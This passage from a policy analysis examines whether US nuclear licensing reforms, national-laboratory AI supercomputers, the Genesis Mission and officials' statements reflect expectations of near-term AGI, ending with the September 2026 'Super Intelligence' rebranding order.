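- **A new set of licensing rules, Part 53.** The old rules assumed that water cools the reactor, so developers of other designs had to ask for exemptions. Part 53 could bring approval within 18 months and halve the cost of applying, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*.
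- **Use of test data.** Companies can support a commercial application with results from Energy Department and military test reactors, but must explain how the commercial plant would differ (Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026)).
- **Shorter hearings.** When opponents challenge an application, the hearing can begin before NRC staff finish their technical review. Most should take about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).
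- **A smaller role for outside experts.** The NRC's independent safety committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

The rule on test data makes the Idaho and Utah tests more useful, though a zero-power test can support only part of an application.

Trump wanted the whole revision finished within 18 months, by November 23, 2026. By May, the NRC had completed 5 of 27 planned rules. It proposed a 553-page overhaul of licensing around the start of July, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). Newsroom America reported that the agency was still proposing broad changes to its reactor rules on September 11. That left ten weeks to take comments and write the final versions.

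The order also called for staff cuts at the NRC, although it allowed the licensing teams to grow. Freed, who supports the 400 GW goal, thought all five commissioners had put safety first when reviewing new designs, but he described the agency as understaffed and under pressure to bypass important steps.

### How long nuclear projects take

The time from decision to electricity ranges from about a year for some upgrades to more than 15 years for a new plant.

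| Type of project | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades to running plants | Energy Department program launched in March 2026 | Goals of 2.5 GW by 2027 and 5 GW by 2029 |
| Restart | Palisades, Michigan, 800 MW | Federal loan offer in March 2024; not yet back in service in May 2026 |
| Restart | Crane, Pennsylvania, 835 MW | Announced in September 2024, with a later target of 2027 |
| Small reactor | NuScale | Nearly six years for approval of the design; first project canceled |
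| Large reactors | Vogtle Units 3 and 4, Georgia, about 2.2 GW | License application in March 2008; service in July 2023 and April 2024 |

An upgrade, or "uprate," gets more power from a reactor that already has a license, a site and a grid connection. Owners can use better instruments to run closer to the plant's limits, or install larger turbines and pumps. The 5 GW goal is about 5% of the capacity now operating.

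Restarts are also relatively quick, but few closed plants are in good enough condition. Palisades shut down in 2022 and would be the first US nuclear plant to return after entering decommissioning, according to the Department of Energy. The department also lent $1 billion for Crane in November 2025, and in a July 2026 fact sheet it described retired nuclear plants as "being brought back online." Together, Palisades and Crane could supply about 1.6 GW, roughly enough for one site the size of Colossus 2, including cooling.

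Small reactors are meant to be quicker to build than large ones because factories can make more of the parts, but projects can still be delayed or cancelled before construction starts. NuScale submitted its design to the NRC in 2017 and got final approval in January 2023. By then the expected price of power from its first project, in Idaho, had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, and the project was cancelled later that year, according to the website Live in the Future. In June 2026 the NRC was only beginning its environmental review of two small reactors planned beside the old Palisades plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*.

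Vogtle has the only large reactors recently built from scratch in the United States. Its owners waited almost four years for a license and another 11 for the first reactor to enter service. The two reactors opened about seven years late, and their cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. That is about $16 billion per gigawatt, more than four times the planned cost per gigawatt of the Portsmouth gas plants, although a reactor uses cheaper fuel and can run for much longer.

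These figures suggest that faster licensing can solve only a small part of the problem for large plants. An 18-month decision would have saved Vogtle about two and a half years, while construction delays added seven. The NRC's draft analysis of Part 53 estimated savings of up to $68 million per applicant, about 0.2% of Vogtle's cost.

The orders also address construction. Trump asked for large reactors with complete designs, and he wanted strict limits on when the NRC could demand changes after building had begun. At Vogtle, workers repeatedly had to stop while engineers solved problems and sometimes sought the regulator's approval. Companies that build the same design again should avoid some of those delays.

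### Money for ten large reactors

On June 23, 2026, the Energy Department announced $17.5 billion in loans to support ten reactors from Westinghouse, which designed Vogtle's, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Trump Energy Department To Provide $17.5B for Large-Scale Nuclear Power Projects*. The department itself describes the loans more narrowly, as money for supply-chain items that take a long time to make, so that manufacturers can start on them early.

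If ten new reactors each cost as much as one of Vogtle's, the total would be $175 billion, ten times the loans. Even at half that price, utilities and private investors would have to provide most of the money.

Trump's goal was to have ten large reactors under construction, rather than operating, by 2030. To start building by then, a developer that expected the NRC to take the full 18 months to review its application would have to apply by the middle of 2028. If construction took six years, ten reactors started in 2030 would open around 2036 and add about 11 GW.

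The 2050 goal is much further from being met. Third Way counted 97 GW of existing nuclear capacity and at most 14 GW from all active new projects and restarts, which leaves 289 GW of the goal not covered by any project. To close that gap by 2050, the country would have to complete about 12 GW a year, or more than ten large reactors, starting immediately.

### A reactor application filed in 2026

A new reactor must be licensed and then built before it can supply power. If a company applies in mid-2026 and the NRC takes 18 months, the license arrives at the start of 2028. If construction then takes six years, about half as long as at Vogtle, the reactor opens at the start of 2034.

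| Reactor | Construction time | First power with an 18-month review | First power with instant approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, built at Vogtle's pace | 11.4 years | Mid-2039 | Late 2037 |
| Large, built about twice as fast | 6 years | Early 2034 | Mid-2032 |
| Small | 3 years | Early 2031 | Mid-2029 |

The three-year figure for a small reactor is an optimistic guess, since no American company has a commercial plant of this kind to confirm it. A developer could save some time by preparing the site and ordering heavy parts before it gets the license.

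In March 2025 Anthropic expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and Sam Altman reportedly told Trump that AGI would arrive before his term ended in January 2029. Every date in the table is later than both forecasts, even those that assume the NRC approves the application the day it arrives. A company would have had to apply in mid-2021, almost four years before Trump signed the orders, to open a large reactor with a six-year construction time by January 2029. Anthropic also called new nuclear plants impractical for 2028 in its own plan.

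In the nuclear program, only upgrades and restarts could help a developer before then. The industrial-base order gives them priority, along with new construction. But 5 GW of upgrades is less than 2% of the 300 GW that Trump wanted to add by 2050.

### Why the administration backed a slow source of power

The best-supported explanation is that officials wanted nuclear power for reasons that had little to do with AGI. Much of the policy predated Trump's executive orders. In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write what became Part 53, and in 2024 it passed another law to speed up licensing. The Biden administration set up a working group to control the cost and delays of large reactors, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Steps to Bolster Domestic Nuclear Industry* (2024). In November 2024, the administration proposed building 200 GW of new nuclear capacity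 by mid-century, a target that Trump raised, as Kaufman points out in *13 takeaways from Trump's executive orders on nuclear power*. Two months before the orders, Energy Secretary Chris Wright relaunched a $900 million Biden-era program for small reactors, according to Breakthrough Energy's *With Trump’s support, nuclear energy eyes a revival*.

Trump's own reasons were mostly about energy and industry. He wanted to reduce dependence on foreign uranium, create jobs, and sell American reactors abroad, with at least 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements to open markets. In the NRC order, he favored plants that operators can turn on when needed over "intermittent power," as he did in his policies on coal and wind. The July 4 deadline was symbolic. The Breakthrough Journal, which defends the test program, concedes that the date met no specific need.

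The idea of an AI race also appears in the case for new reactors, most clearly in the industrial-base order's reference to AI. A long contest with China could justify reactors that won't open until the 2030s.

Officials may also have doubted that AGI was close. The 2050 goal and the treatment of AI as one growing industry among several are consistent with that. This evidence is weak by itself, because a government that expects AGI in 2028 still has to plan for highways, pensions and power plants. The restrictions on wind and solar are better evidence.

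Officials may also have expected AI to need a great deal of electricity long after AGI arrived. Companies would still have to run the systems they had built, and a reactor can operate for 60 years or more. This argument does not appear in the orders, however, and someone who expected AGI to transform science and engineering might hesitate to commit to today's reactor designs for so long. Microsoft's 20-year agreement to buy power from Crane shows that at least one large customer expects lasting demand, though ordinary cloud computing and AI products would be enough to explain that expectation.

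Gas could supply data centers until the reactors were ready. The National Nuclear Security Administration describes the power supply planned for Savannah River as "natural gas bridging to nuclear energy." This is a sensible way to open a site early if the developer can get turbines, but the announcement came 14 months after the nuclear orders, which do not mention such a plan. Officials would also need a reason other than speed, such as fuel security or long-lasting demand, to replace the gas with nuclear power later.

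The national-security order fits an AGI timeline better than the other orders do. Its target dates, November 2027 and September 2028, fall within the period when AI companies expected AGI, and it provides fuel specifically for reactors that could power AI. But both dates also fall within Trump's term, and the reactors that Aalo and Antares could deliver by then would be far too small to run a frontier training site.

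## National-laboratory supercomputers and the Genesis Mission

The Energy Department also wanted more AI computing for its own scientists. In October 2025 it announced nine supercomputers at three national laboratories. Companies would help pay for some of them in return for a share of the computing power. A month later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program that uses AI to speed up scientific research. Officials compared it with the Manhattan Project, but Trump's order does not mention AGI. The largest planned supercomputer would have only about a sixth of the computing capacity of the largest private data center.

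### How the partnerships work

Usually a laboratory decides what kind of computer it needs, invites companies to bid, pays the winner with money from Congress, and controls the finished machine. Discovery, a computer for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, came from a competitive procurement, according to the laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025).

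Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted a faster method. He told reporters that he had personally offered companies the department's land, scientists and 17 laboratories, and asked what deal would suit both sides, according to FedScoop's *Nvidia, Oracle to build Energy Department’s largest AI supercomputer* (2025). Under the new model, the department hosts a computer that the companies supply and fund, and both use it, an official said in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025).

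The laboratory gets a computer without waiting for Congress to cover the full price, and the company gets a site, a well-known customer and computing time. Scientists can't use the company's share of that time. If a company financed a machine with 10,000 GPUs and kept half the time, researchers would have the equivalent of 5,000 GPUs. The October announcements did not give the split of computing time.

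The department announced these six large systems, along with three smaller ones at Argonne, near Chicago:

| Computer | Laboratory | Main chips | Partners | Cost and terms | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | NVIDIA, Oracle | Shared investment and use; no cost announced | In early development in mid-2026, with no opening date |
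| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | NVIDIA, Oracle | Shared investment and use; no cost announced | In early development in mid-2026 |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X GPUs | AMD, HPE, Oracle | Shared use; $1 billion together with Discovery | Planned for early 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X GPUs | HPE, AMD | Competitive procurement | Delivery due in 2028, operation in 2029 |
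| Mission | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | HPE, NVIDIA | Depends on money from Congress | Full deployment due in 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | HPE, NVIDIA | Depends on money from Congress | Full deployment due in 2028 |

The $1 billion for Lux and Discovery combines public and private money, according to AMD (2025). Mission and Vision, the two computers at Los Alamos in New Mexico, are closer to traditional government machines. Executive Gov reports that scientists will use Mission to check and modernize nuclear weapons without test explosions, and Vision for AI research in national security, energy and science. The laboratory first planned to have both running in 2027. By July 2026, the department's nuclear weapons agency expected to finish deploying them in 2027 and 2028, and the first server was about to arrive for testing (NNSA, 2026).

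Solstice is the largest and least certain of the machines. Its smaller companion, Equinox, was due in the first half of 2026, according to E&E News' *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer*. But Argonne National Laboratory's web page *Genesis Mission*, from around the middle of that year, describes both as "still in early stages of development."

In July 2026 Argonne asked companies and universities how they could help build and use a supercomputing center with 100,000 GPUs. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment within 18 months (Smith 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). If that sum covered all the GPUs, it would come to $60,000 each, a little more than the $50,000 in OpenAI's 2024 plan for a 5 GW campus. The center is probably the Solstice project in a new form, since it would have the same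 laboratory, chip supplier and number of GPUs. If so, Argonne was still looking for most of the money nine months after the department announced Solstice.

Argonne also wanted to hear from organizations that might sponsor the center or reserve computing time there, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). NVIDIA had already said that Solstice would include "industry investments and use cases." An AI company could therefore use part of a government laboratory's computer much as it would use a rented data center.

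### Questions about the contracts

The October announcements omitted the companies' share of the cost, and laboratory spokespeople gave no further details, according to *DOE to Build Nine New Supercomputers at National Labs* (Zhang, 2025). Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, could not tell who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located, or what research it was for.

Electricity for Solstice could cost roughly $105 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. It would be a 200 MW system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. govt*, and would use about 1.75 TWh if it drew that much all year. If the department paid that bill and gave up half the computing time, the deal would be much less attractive than the companies' investment suggests.

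Because Wright approached companies directly, it is also hard to judge whether the department got good terms. Another supplier might have offered the laboratories more computing time or asked for less in return. Discovery is the only one of the Oak Ridge and Argonne machines that the department said it had obtained through a competitive procurement. Argonne's July 2026 request did invite additional partners, but NVIDIA had already signed on to supply the GPUs.

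NVIDIA's control of both chips and software raised a separate concern. The company supplies chips for seven of the nine machines, and it had bought SchedMD, the company behind Slurm, a program that schedules jobs on supercomputers. Government contracts for supercomputers often require Slurm. In an April 2026 letter to Wright and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), critics of the purchase warned that NVIDIA could use this control to make competitors' hardware harder to install and support. Slurm is open source, so laboratories could keep using it without NVIDIA, but they would need someone else to maintain it. The AMD machines at Oak Ridge give the department a second chip supplier, but they would also suffer most if Slurm began to work better with NVIDIA's chips.

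### What the Genesis order requires

Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), on November 24, 2025. It directed the Energy Department to create an "American Science and Security Platform" that would connect the laboratories' supercomputers and commercial cloud computing with scientific data the government has collected over decades. Researchers would use the data to train models for particular sciences, and would build AI agents that can plan and run parts of an experiment.

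The platform would also include automated laboratories. In the search for a new alloy, for example, a model could suggest thousands of mixtures, and a supercomputer could simulate them and discard the least promising. Robots could then make and test the best few. The results, including the failures, would go into the model's training data to improve its next suggestions, a cycle the administration calls a closed loop.

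Counting from the day Trump signed it, the order set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Task for the Energy Secretary |
|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Give the White House a list of at least 20 scientific and technical challenges |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify the computing, storage and networks available |
| March 24, 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add data from other sources |
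| July 22, 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories and factories that AI could direct |
| August 21, 2026 | Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge |
| November 24, 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges on February 12, 2026, according to Zhang's *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (2026). By July it was offering researchers access to the platform, including AI models from its industry partners.

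The Genesis Mission's best-known goal, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, comes from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), not from the executive order. The announcement did not explain how the department would measure productivity or impact. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* used the vaguer phrase "dramatically expand" and argued that scientific progress had stalled even though research budgets had grown since the 1990s.

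The order provided no money, so the full plan depends on Congress, other agencies and private partners, as the research group LawAI pointed out.

### Projects and money in the first year

The department made its first large awards in December 2025, totaling $320 million, mostly for work at national laboratories (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). It then opened a $293 million competition to a wider group of researchers, who submitted more than 5,000 proposals. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who runs the Genesis Mission, called it the largest solicitation in the department's history, about two and a half times the size of the next largest (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

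In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for the Genesis Mission. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit groups four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to use AI to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply.

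In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first-year total at 297 projects. One team will build a computer replica of a fusion machine and use it to improve how the real one runs. Others will design enzymes, map underground heat for geothermal power, or develop chips that can survive in space. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that the department also announced $96 million for early-career researchers.

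Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at a summit in July 2026 that federal agencies were committing more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The December awards, the $293 million competition and the October awards total less than $800 million, even if none of that money overlaps. Most of the $5 billion must therefore be in other programs, other agencies' budgets or future awards. It may not all be new money from Congress, because agencies can commit funds they already have.

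Private partners promised over $800 million more, according to *The Genesis Mission* (2025), a web page that the Department of Energy updates. Some of this is services rather than cash. Microsoft's $60 million, for example, consists of $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years and $20 million in technical support.

Axios reported that critics objected to the administration promoting AI for science while cutting federal science agencies. Gil's office also faced accusations in news reports that it had taken money from other research to pay for Genesis. Gil rejected those reports in a November interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

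The list of projects is consistent with either side's account. Several of the October awards are in fields the department has supported for decades, such as particle physics and fusion. Some scientists may have lost an ordinary grant and won a Genesis grant for similar work, while colleagues whose research had no use for AI simply lost funding. Gil told Axios in June that Congress needed to appropriate more for science and pass a law making the Genesis Mission permanent. A larger budget would ease the conflict, but his request does not show where the first year's money came from. The best evidence would be what each of the office's programs spent on research outside Genesis before and after the order.

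### Computing power compared with private clusters

A government AGI project would need enough computing to train a leading model, and Solstice would have it, at least by 2026 standards. A 200 MW machine would match about 250,000 H100 chips if it had the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's campus in Abilene. That is a sixth of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest private site. It is still enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, in about 12 days.

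The Department of Energy expects researchers to train "new frontier models" for open science on Solstice and Equinox, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). The machines' size therefore does not rule out an AGI project.

The Department of Energy is unlikely to train a leading AI model on its supercomputers, given how it plans to use them. Thousands of researchers would share Solstice with each other and with the companies that paid for it, while an AI company can give most of a cluster to one model. The department would also need the companies' unpublished training methods, which account for much of their recent progress. It gives Genesis researchers access to the companies' existing models instead of trying to reproduce those methods.

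The plans are also small compared with proposals for a real national AGI project. Epoch AI estimated that such a project could carry out a training run roughly 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by the end of 2027. Solstice would need about 63 years to do that much computation at the 40% utilization assumed in the 12-day example. The $5 billion in federal commitments is less than a sixth of the estimated cost of the Abilene campus, and the government is spreading it over hundreds of projects.

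### The Manhattan Project comparison and AGI

Wright had already called AI the next Manhattan Project in July 2025, when he chose four department sites for private data centers. Trump's Genesis order described a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. The same day, the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) presented Genesis as inspired by the Apollo program, and Wright mentioned both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Officials seem to have used these names for any large national effort in science.

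The comparison with the Manhattan Project has some historical basis, since the Energy Department and its laboratories grew out of that project. The goals of Genesis also include keeping nuclear weapons safe and reliable, and one of its challenges is to design weapons systems faster.

But the Manhattan Project was a secret, government-funded wartime program to build one kind of weapon. Genesis has 26 challenges on its first list, universities lead most of the projects chosen in July, and the department is asking private investors to finance its largest computer. The US-China Commission had used the same comparison a year earlier for a program to acquire AGI, a goal that Trump did not adopt in the Genesis order.

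The order does not mention AGI or an equivalent. Its closest reference is a plan for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. An AGI could do that work, but so could much narrower systems, and the order calls for models that specialize in particular sciences. It also promises a "dramatic acceleration in AI development" but does not say how capable the AI should become. The October 2026 awards refer to "Super Intelligence," but by then that was the government's name for ordinary AI.

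Trump gave other reasons for the program. The order opens by describing a race for global dominance in technology, and later lists faster discovery, national security and energy dominance among its aims. The department describes the mission under the headings of energy dominance, discovery science and national security.

The goal of doubling scientific productivity in ten years is further evidence that Genesis was not planned around a short AGI timeline. It requires growth of about 7% a year, which would be a great achievement by historical standards but a modest one if AI could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027, as Anthropic forecast. An official who believed that forecast might still support Genesis, because a very capable AI would need good data and automated laboratories to test its ideas, but would probably expect scientific output to double sooner.

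## What officials said about AGI

While making these policies, officials in the Biden and Trump administrations mostly talked about competition and national security. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, made the clearest statement that extremely powerful AI was only a few years away, after he had left the White House. Two of Trump's AI advisers said publicly in August 2025 that AGI was not imminent.

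The date of a statement affects how much it can prove. Officials speaking before a decision may choose the reasons most likely to win support for it, while those speaking afterward know how events turned out and may remember having more foresight than they did.

### The Biden White House

On the day Biden signed his order on federal sites, Harris (2025) said in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order* that the new data centers would maintain the country's competitive advantage and safeguard its national security. She also thought AI's need for electricity would help the United States lead in clean-energy technology. The order gave similar reasons.

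In a March 2025 interview, less than two months after Buchanan left office, the journalist Ezra Klein asked him why the administration had done so little if it believed that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Buchanan replied that he and his colleagues had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left, and that the next administration would have to deal with it. He gave export controls on chips and the AI Safety Institute as examples of that foundation. He saw no contradiction between expecting the technology soon and having no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028.

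This is good evidence that a senior adviser expected AGI, or something close to it, during Trump's term. It is weaker evidence that this expectation drove the data-center order. The order fits Buchanan's description, since its data centers would have opened almost three years after Biden left office, but almost any long-term technology policy would fit it too.

In late 2025, Buchanan said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computation, had convinced him by 2020 that computing power would matter greatly in international affairs. He and a few colleagues brought that belief to the White House in 2021, when they could not prove it. But he said the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies," and that the officials had justified them by pointing to nuclear weapons and code-breaking before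 they considered very powerful AI. He called the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, a supply-chain policy that had nothing to do with AGI.

When the host suggested that it would be foolish to stake a country's whole future on superintelligence, Buchanan agreed, but he still thought the United States should never give up its lead in AI. In his view, a lead in computing power only gave the country time, which it would waste if its military and intelligence agencies were slow to use the models.

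Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a similar argument in a September 2022 speech, while the chip controls were being prepared. He called for keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. This is an argument for racing other countries, and it applies whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Buchanan credits Sullivan with listening to the AI team when most of the White House was occupied with COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

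### The Trump administration in 2025

Trump's appointees talked about an AI race from the beginning. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned at his confirmation hearing in January 2025 that the country would lose the AI arms race to China without more baseload power, which runs around the clock. A week later Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance," according to the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

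In May 2025, two months before the July orders, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read a paper by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* scenario describes superhuman AI arriving within a few years. Vance did not endorse its dates. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too.

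On July 23, the day of the permitting order, Trump promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence," the trade publication CIO Dive reported. David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told reporters that there was a global competition to lead in AI and that the administration wanted the United States to win it.

The AI Action Plan came out the same day. Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, was its main staff drafter, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. AEI's *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* called the plan "conspicuously silent" on AGI and superintelligence, and Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* made the same complaint. The omission is weak evidence of Ball's own views, because a staff member drafting a plan for the president has to write what the White House will approve.

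Officials spoke most directly about AGI timelines a few weeks later, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it less impressive than expected. Sacks wrote on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff to AGI had been wrong, and that competing companies' models were instead reaching similar performance. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, said the idea of imminent AGI was a harmful distraction and had effectively been proven wrong.

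Sacks and Krishnan both helped to make AI policy, and they spoke while the administration was still deciding much of it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright's request for new grid rules, the Genesis Mission and most of the emergency orders for coal plants came later. It would be strange for Sacks or Krishnan to support those measures in the belief that AGI was about to arrive. Other officials may have disagreed with them, and Wright had more control over the measures on power and land. He expressed urgency when he publicly compared AI with the Manhattan Project, but he did not give a date for AGI in that comparison.

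Krishnan was still discussing the subject in October 2025, when he put questions to supporters of a public statement against building superintelligence, according to *AI 140 Trying to Hold the Line*. His questions show that the White House was aware of the debate, but not that he had changed his mind about timing.

### What changed in 2026

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, was still dismissing "speculative risks." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he told other governments that adoption was the "critical bottleneck" in getting economic benefits from AI, and did not mention AGI or superintelligence.

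That emphasis on adoption fits a view of AI as a powerful but fairly ordinary technology that businesses have to learn to use. Someone who expected AGI within two years might worry more about who would build and control it. But Kratsios was also there to promote American AI exports, and an audience of possible customers would have been more interested in using AI soon than in forecasts of AGI.

By June the administration was paying more attention to the dangers of advanced models. In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also raises "new national security considerations." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new way to attack computer systems. The order also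 set up a voluntary program to evaluate frontier models and give the government early access to them, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Senior officials had reportedly discussed having the government acquire shares in major AI companies.

Kratsios had changed his emphasis by September 23, when he spoke to the United Nations Security Council. He still opposed new international bodies to govern AI, but he also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity and prosecuting harmful uses, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Six days later, Vance was still saying that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

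Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that AI "will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and promised to encourage it, "not rein it in" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). In the same speech, he compared warnings that AI could kill everyone to what he called the climate-change hoax. In December he was slightly more cautious, saying that AI "might be too super" at times and that the country had to be a little careful with it.

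These statements show growing concern about what AI could do, especially in cyberattacks. None gives a date for AGI. A technology could also have larger effects than the industrial revolution over several decades even if it could not match people at most kinds of work by 2028.

Even if some officials came to believe in 2026 that AGI was near, that could explain only why officials continued or added to the measures of 2025, not why they introduced them.

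### Counting words in the orders

AGI does not appear in Biden's order on federal sites, the July 2025 permitting order, the Genesis order, or the orders on coal, nuclear power and the energy emergency. A president usually states his reasons at the opening of an order, so the openings give some idea of what the drafters wanted to emphasize instead.

The table below shows how often certain words appear in the openings of Biden's order and the Genesis order, both published by the Federal Register, and in Trump's first AI order. It also covers two White House documents: the opening quotation in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and the start of the December order on national AI rules, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The last three rows are from 2026. The counts include plurals but not related words such as "competitiveness".

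| Text | Passage counted | AGI, general intelligence or superintelligence | Frontier | Race | China, adversaries or competitors | Dominance | Energy prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's data-center order, January 2025 | First three sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trump's first AI order, January 2025 | Statement of policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Opening quotation from Trump | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
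| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | First two sentences | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Order on national AI rules, December 2025 | First two sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kratsios's speech in India, February 2026 | Whole speech | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| AI security order, June 2026 | First three sentences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Super Intelligence order, September 2026 | Paragraph explaining the new name | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

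The most consistent pattern is the use of "dominance," which appears in all four of Trump's 2025 passages and not in Biden's. Word choice also depends partly on the audience. In India, Kratsios used "adoption" 14 times and never used "dominance," which might have put off the governments he wanted as partners.

Officials also used "frontier" in different senses. In Biden's order, it is part of a definition that determined which data centers could use federal sites, while in the Action Plan quotation and the Genesis order it is a metaphor for scientific discovery. A program that counted every use of the word as a sign of interest in the most advanced models would misclassify the metaphorical uses.

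Counting words in short passages misses a great deal. Biden's first three sentences do not contain "race," but later in the order he described competitors "racing to take the lead." The counts for energy prices are zero because of the choice of documents, since Trump wrote at length about high prices in the energy emergency order. Counting words in whole documents would avoid the first problem but create another, because a 28-page plan tends to use any given word more often than a two-page order.

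A count of officials' arguments can show which ones they were willing to make in public, but not which one persuaded them or whether they held a belief they didn't mention.

### Super Intelligence as a federal label

The table's only entry for superintelligence comes from an order that changed the term's meaning. On September 29, 2026, in the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence," or "SI," in letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other material that is not part of a law.

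The AI industry usually reserves the word "superintelligence" for AI beyond human ability, but the order defines it far more broadly. Giella (2026) reported on December 6, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that the definition covers whatever already counted as artificial intelligence under an existing law. That includes any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a hurricane forecasting model or software that recommends movies.

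If an agency published 100 documents about AI in August 2026 and 100 similar ones in October, a search for "super intelligence" could find none of the first set and all of the second, even if nobody at the agency had changed their mind. A researcher who did not know about the order might conclude that the government had started planning for superhuman machines.

The Energy Department announced its October awards for the Genesis Mission as advancing "Super Intelligence for science," but half of the 12 larger projects still have "AI" in their names, according to Giella. One of them is software to help scientists understand what is underground. The use of "Super Intelligence" in a federal document after September 29 is therefore no evidence that the document's writer believes in AGI.

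In the order's explanation of the name, Trump wrote that today's frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence and increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence." He praised existing systems but did not forecast what later ones will do. Read literally, his statement would mean that superintelligence was already arriving, but the government's plans for data centers and reactors in the 2030s are not based on that assumption.

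Trump explained the name change at the UN by saying that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake." He had asked his followers on Truth Social to vote on a new name, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, linked the change to fears that public anger about AI and data centers would hold the industry back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had begun calling data centers "super intelligence factories." In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence."

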